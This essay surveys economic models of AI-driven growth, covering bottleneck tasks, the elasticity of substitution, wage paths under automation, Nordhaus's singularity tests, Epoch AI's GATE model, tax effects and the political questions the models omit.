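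The tenfold limit is exact only if the tasks must stay in fixed proportions. A restaurant with too few waiters can partly make up for it by serving larger portions. As with AI researchers and computers, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution. The table applies the formula of Aghion and colleagues to an economy where people once did everything, machines have become unlimited, and every worker has moved to the tasks that remain.

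| Share of the original work that still needs people | Largest rise in output per worker, fixed proportions | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 72 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |
| None | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Even with a bottleneck, wealth can increase enormously. Output could rise 27-fold over twenty years without growth exploding in the strict sense, and people living through that rise would probably not be disappointed.

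Jones and Tonetti, who call the remaining human tasks "weak links", get much smaller gains in a related calculation. They suppose that machines take over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. For software alone, about 2% of the economy, the gain is under 1%. But these calculations hold everything else fixed, so displaced workers add nothing to the rest of the economy. If the displaced cognitive workers moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, they would double the labour in those jobs, and the gain would be about 48%. That is two and a half times the published figure, though still small compared with infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

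If the elasticity is exactly 1, output can become infinite while people still do much of the work. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, automating half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research can be enough. (According to a note on Jones's copy of the chapter, a step in the printed proof is wrong. The economist Philip Trammell has a correct proof, and the note links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.) With an elasticity above 1, machines could cause an explosion without any further automation, since production wouldn't strictly require workers. No such explosion has happened, which is one reason Aghion and colleagues prefer values below 1.

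Growth could also stay moderate in these models, even with superhuman machines. Ideas may keep getting harder to find, even for machines, and physical laws limit some essential processes. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants improved only modestly, because thermodynamics limits how much work they can get from heat. And if machines could copy any invention immediately, inventors would earn nothing from it, so companies would stop paying for the research that still needed people.

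### Wages before and after the last task

The same bottleneck that limits output can greatly raise the pay of the people in it. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year making tables that each take ten hours of work, all of it done by the worker. When machines take over nine of those hours and become almost free, the worker can make ten times as many tables, and human time is the only thing still scarce. Employers competing for that time will bid the worker's pay up towards $500,000.

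Now suppose that a machine can already do the remaining hour, but that matching one worker's output with it costs $4 million a year, and that this cost halves every 18 months. For four and a half years nobody buys the machine and the worker notices nothing. Then the cost reaches $500,000, and from that point no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs, so pay must fall with it. Five years later the worker is back at $50,000, and five years after that the job pays less than $5,000.

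Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* shows this pattern in a deliberately simple model that takes the rate of technical progress as given. At first, computers do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and wages rise as computers improve because better machines make human work more valuable. Eventually computers do most jobs. Wages can then fall as fast as computer prices, while the economy grows at least ten times as fast as before. Wage trends from the early stage would therefore mislead anyone who used them to predict wages in the later one.

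The early stage could last a long time. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining human tasks every year. People end up with very few tasks, yet labour still receives about two-thirds of all income because those tasks are essential and expensive.

The economist Anton Korinek describes a race between automation and investment in equipment. In his account, tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a line that keeps rising. If there are always more complex tasks above the line, and it rises slowly enough, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a ceiling, wages collapse when the line reaches it. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation frees workers faster than investors build the equipment that would make them productive elsewhere. So whether wages were rising or falling wouldn't show how close full automation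 was.

Wages need not collapse even when no task strictly requires a person. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* considers an economy where capital can produce everything alone but people still add something. A simple formula that behaves this way is

*Y* = *K* + √(*KL*)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. With one worker and one unit of capital, output is 2 and the wage is 0.5, a quarter of the total. With 10,000 units of capital, output is 10,100 and the wage is 50. The worker earns a hundred times as much but receives only half a per cent of output.

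Nordhaus found the same thing in a simulation with constant labour, capital that improves by 10% a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. By year 80, wages are growing at 200% a year, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. He says workers get "small pieces of the increasingly huge mountains of cake". He ran the simulation partly to check his algebra, because the result had surprised him.

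The disagreement with Hanson depends on whether people and machines are perfect substitutes. If a machine can do everything an employer wants from a person, Hanson's argument is hard to refute. Wages can be high only if people contribute something machines can't copy, perhaps because customers want a human nurse or judge. But in that case machines arguably can't do all the work, so the two sides may partly be disagreeing about what "full automation" means.

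Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan reports that he and Hanson nearly agreed on this. They expected wages to fall to subsistence level for both people and machines, but expected people to keep living well above that level. This is possible only if people own assets, such as land or shares in the companies that run the machines.

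### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus tested whether the American economy was heading for a singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20% a year. He first looked at whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper fastest, in which case rapid progress in computing would speed up growth in the whole economy. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, he found a slight tendency in the opposite direction, enough to slow the growth of consumption by about 0.1% a year.

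He then listed six signs that machines were replacing labour fast enough to produce runaway growth.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can easily substitute capital for labour (elasticity above 1) | The elasticity is close to 1, and the data can't show which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Failed |
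| Capital's share of income rises | It has risen by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Passed, but a century or so away |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
| Computers, software and similar assets become a larger share of capital | They have, mainly because of intellectual property | Passed, but more than a century away |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth outside information technology | He found no broad sign of it | Failed |

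The distances come from extending trends in a straight line. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income, and at the recent pace capital's share in the real economy would reach that level in about 2100. He concluded that the singularity is not near. Hanson had discussed an earlier draft in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias and counted four of the six predictions as rejected. The revised paper has three failures and one unclear result.

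These are good tests of Nordhaus's model, in which capital gradually displaces labour over many decades, but weaker tests of whether a growth explosion is coming at all. When human tasks are bottlenecks, an economy can look ordinary until machines take over the last of them. Jones and Tonetti simulate two economies that differ only in whether machines eventually do everything. In their slower scenario, growth in the two is indistinguishable for about 75 years, so Nordhaus's tests could hardly have told them apart during that time. His data also stop in about 2015, before companies had any of the AI systems that people now argue about.

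### The models of 2025 and 2026

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, links three models that economists and AI forecasters had mostly kept separate. The first relates investment in computing power and better algorithms to the capability of AI. The second relates capability to the share of tasks that AI can automate. The third is a growth model in which the extra output pays for more investment, including more computing power, though building quickly costs more. Users can change the inputs on a website and see how the results change.

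This feedback is missing from Acemoglu's estimate, where AI improves productivity but the proceeds don't fund better AI. Including it in GATE requires an estimate of how much computing it would take to automate each further share of the economy. Cotra faced the same difficulty when she tried to estimate the computing needed to train a brain-sized network. Users who disagree about whether the requirement is low or high can each get results from the model that fit their beliefs.

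Jones and Tonetti found from historical data that most past growth came from automation. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but everything else had improved as it did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Automation contributed this much because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year on their main estimate, so the economy gains by moving work from people to machines.

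They then simulated two scenarios. If machines continue to improve at the pace typical of American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 if machines can do every task. If people must permanently keep even 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

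They asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks companies had automated in each year, a measurement they rightly call "heroic". They also found that if ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation were twice as high as they should be, the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Since the slower forecast depends on that gap, I would give its dates much less weight than the explanation of why bottlenecks matter.

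*(No forecast in this literature has a solid measurement underneath it, so this is a complaint about the data more than about Jones and Tonetti.)*

Their critics mostly attack the assumption that automation will be slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the dispute between economists and AI companies is largely about how seriously to take weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of the paper discussed there, and expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Economic history can't settle the dispute, because machines have never taken over the last human task in an economy.

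### Which parts would still work?

The accounting in economic models would still hold if machines did all the work, because every sale is also a purchase and the income from production always equals the value of what the economy produced. If wages fell from 60% of income to 1%, somebody else would receive the other 59%, and forecasters could try to predict who that would be.

Scarcity would also remain, though economists disagree about how much it would matter. To the objection that runaway growth would need impossible amounts of energy, Nordhaus replies that people can use less energy for each unit of output. A desktop computer of his time needed about ten trillion times less power per calculation than ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Aghion and colleagues' power plant example supports the objection. Both are right about their own cases, so a forecaster needs to know which inputs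 resemble computing and which resemble heat engines. The owners of inputs that nobody can multiply, such as land, would probably do very well.

As Moravec assumed, competition should still reward whoever produces more cheaply, whether the producers are people or machines. But if a single company or machine controlled everything, as Bostrom thought possible, there would be no competition, and most of the theory of prices would no longer apply.

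The numbers economists put into their models are much less secure. Researchers estimate the elasticity of substitution from how companies have replaced workers with machines that still needed workers to run them. The estimates range from about 0.4 to about 1, and none of them comes from a machine that replaces a person completely. The saving rate is also uncertain, because people save for old age and for their children, and nobody has observed how much a company run by machines would reinvest. In the earlier example of an economy without workers, raising the reinvested share from 20% to 80% immediately lifts growth from 5% to 29% a year. The formula still works, but economists can't use it to make a useful forecast without knowing that share.

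Taxes on wages would raise much less revenue as machines replaced workers. Suppose wages are 60% of output and a government takes a quarter of them, collecting 15% of output. Automation then doubles output but cuts wages to 6% of it. The same tax now collects 1.5% of the larger output, so revenue falls by four-fifths. The government could tax capital instead, but a budget forecast that assumes today's tax system would be badly wrong.

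In these models, if nobody earned a wage, companies or the owners of capital would still buy the goods. Output goes either to consumption or to investment, so factories could sell machines to each other indefinitely while human consumption stayed flat. The accounts would balance and output would grow very fast. Economists use output as a rough measure of how well people live, but in such an economy the two would be almost unrelated.

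These models all give the income from machines to whoever owns them, and assume that courts, police and voters will continue to respect that ownership. Humans live comfortably in Caplan's account only if this assumption holds. Someone with no wage and no shares gets nothing in these models, and a whole population in that position seems unlikely to leave the property rules unchanged.

### The politics the models leave out

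The most serious objection to the field is that its models leave out the changes that would matter most. People have power partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Full automation would reduce all of these needs at once. It might also give one country or company a decisive advantage over the others, and rivals who expected this would have reason to act beforehand. The conference that produced Aghion and colleagues' chapter did not include the political economy of AI in its programme.

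In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek accept that AI could transform the geopolitical balance of power and "practically anything else". But they limit themselves to growth, wages and labour's share of income, and to the long run instead of the transition. They defend this scope by saying that the paper surveys a wide range of possibilities and does not try to predict which one will happen.

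I think this answer is fair up to a point. A model that shows what follows if property rights hold is useful even to someone who doubts they will, because it shows how much depends on those rights. The answer works less well for papers that give dates. Jones and Tonetti's 2060 and Nordhaus's 2100 are conditional on a century of political stability, which readers rarely mention when they repeat the dates.

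Leaving out the transition also matters, because the danger may come early. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the weak links that delay AI's benefits could bring its risks forward. Growth takes off only after nearly all of an economy's links have improved, whereas an attacker has to break just one. A system that is superhuman only at software might add about 1% to output and still allow someone to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

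Strategy could also change what the growth figures mean. In the earlier example, a country that reinvested 80% of its output would grow at 29% whether it did so because its citizens had everything they wanted or because its government was building machines for a war.
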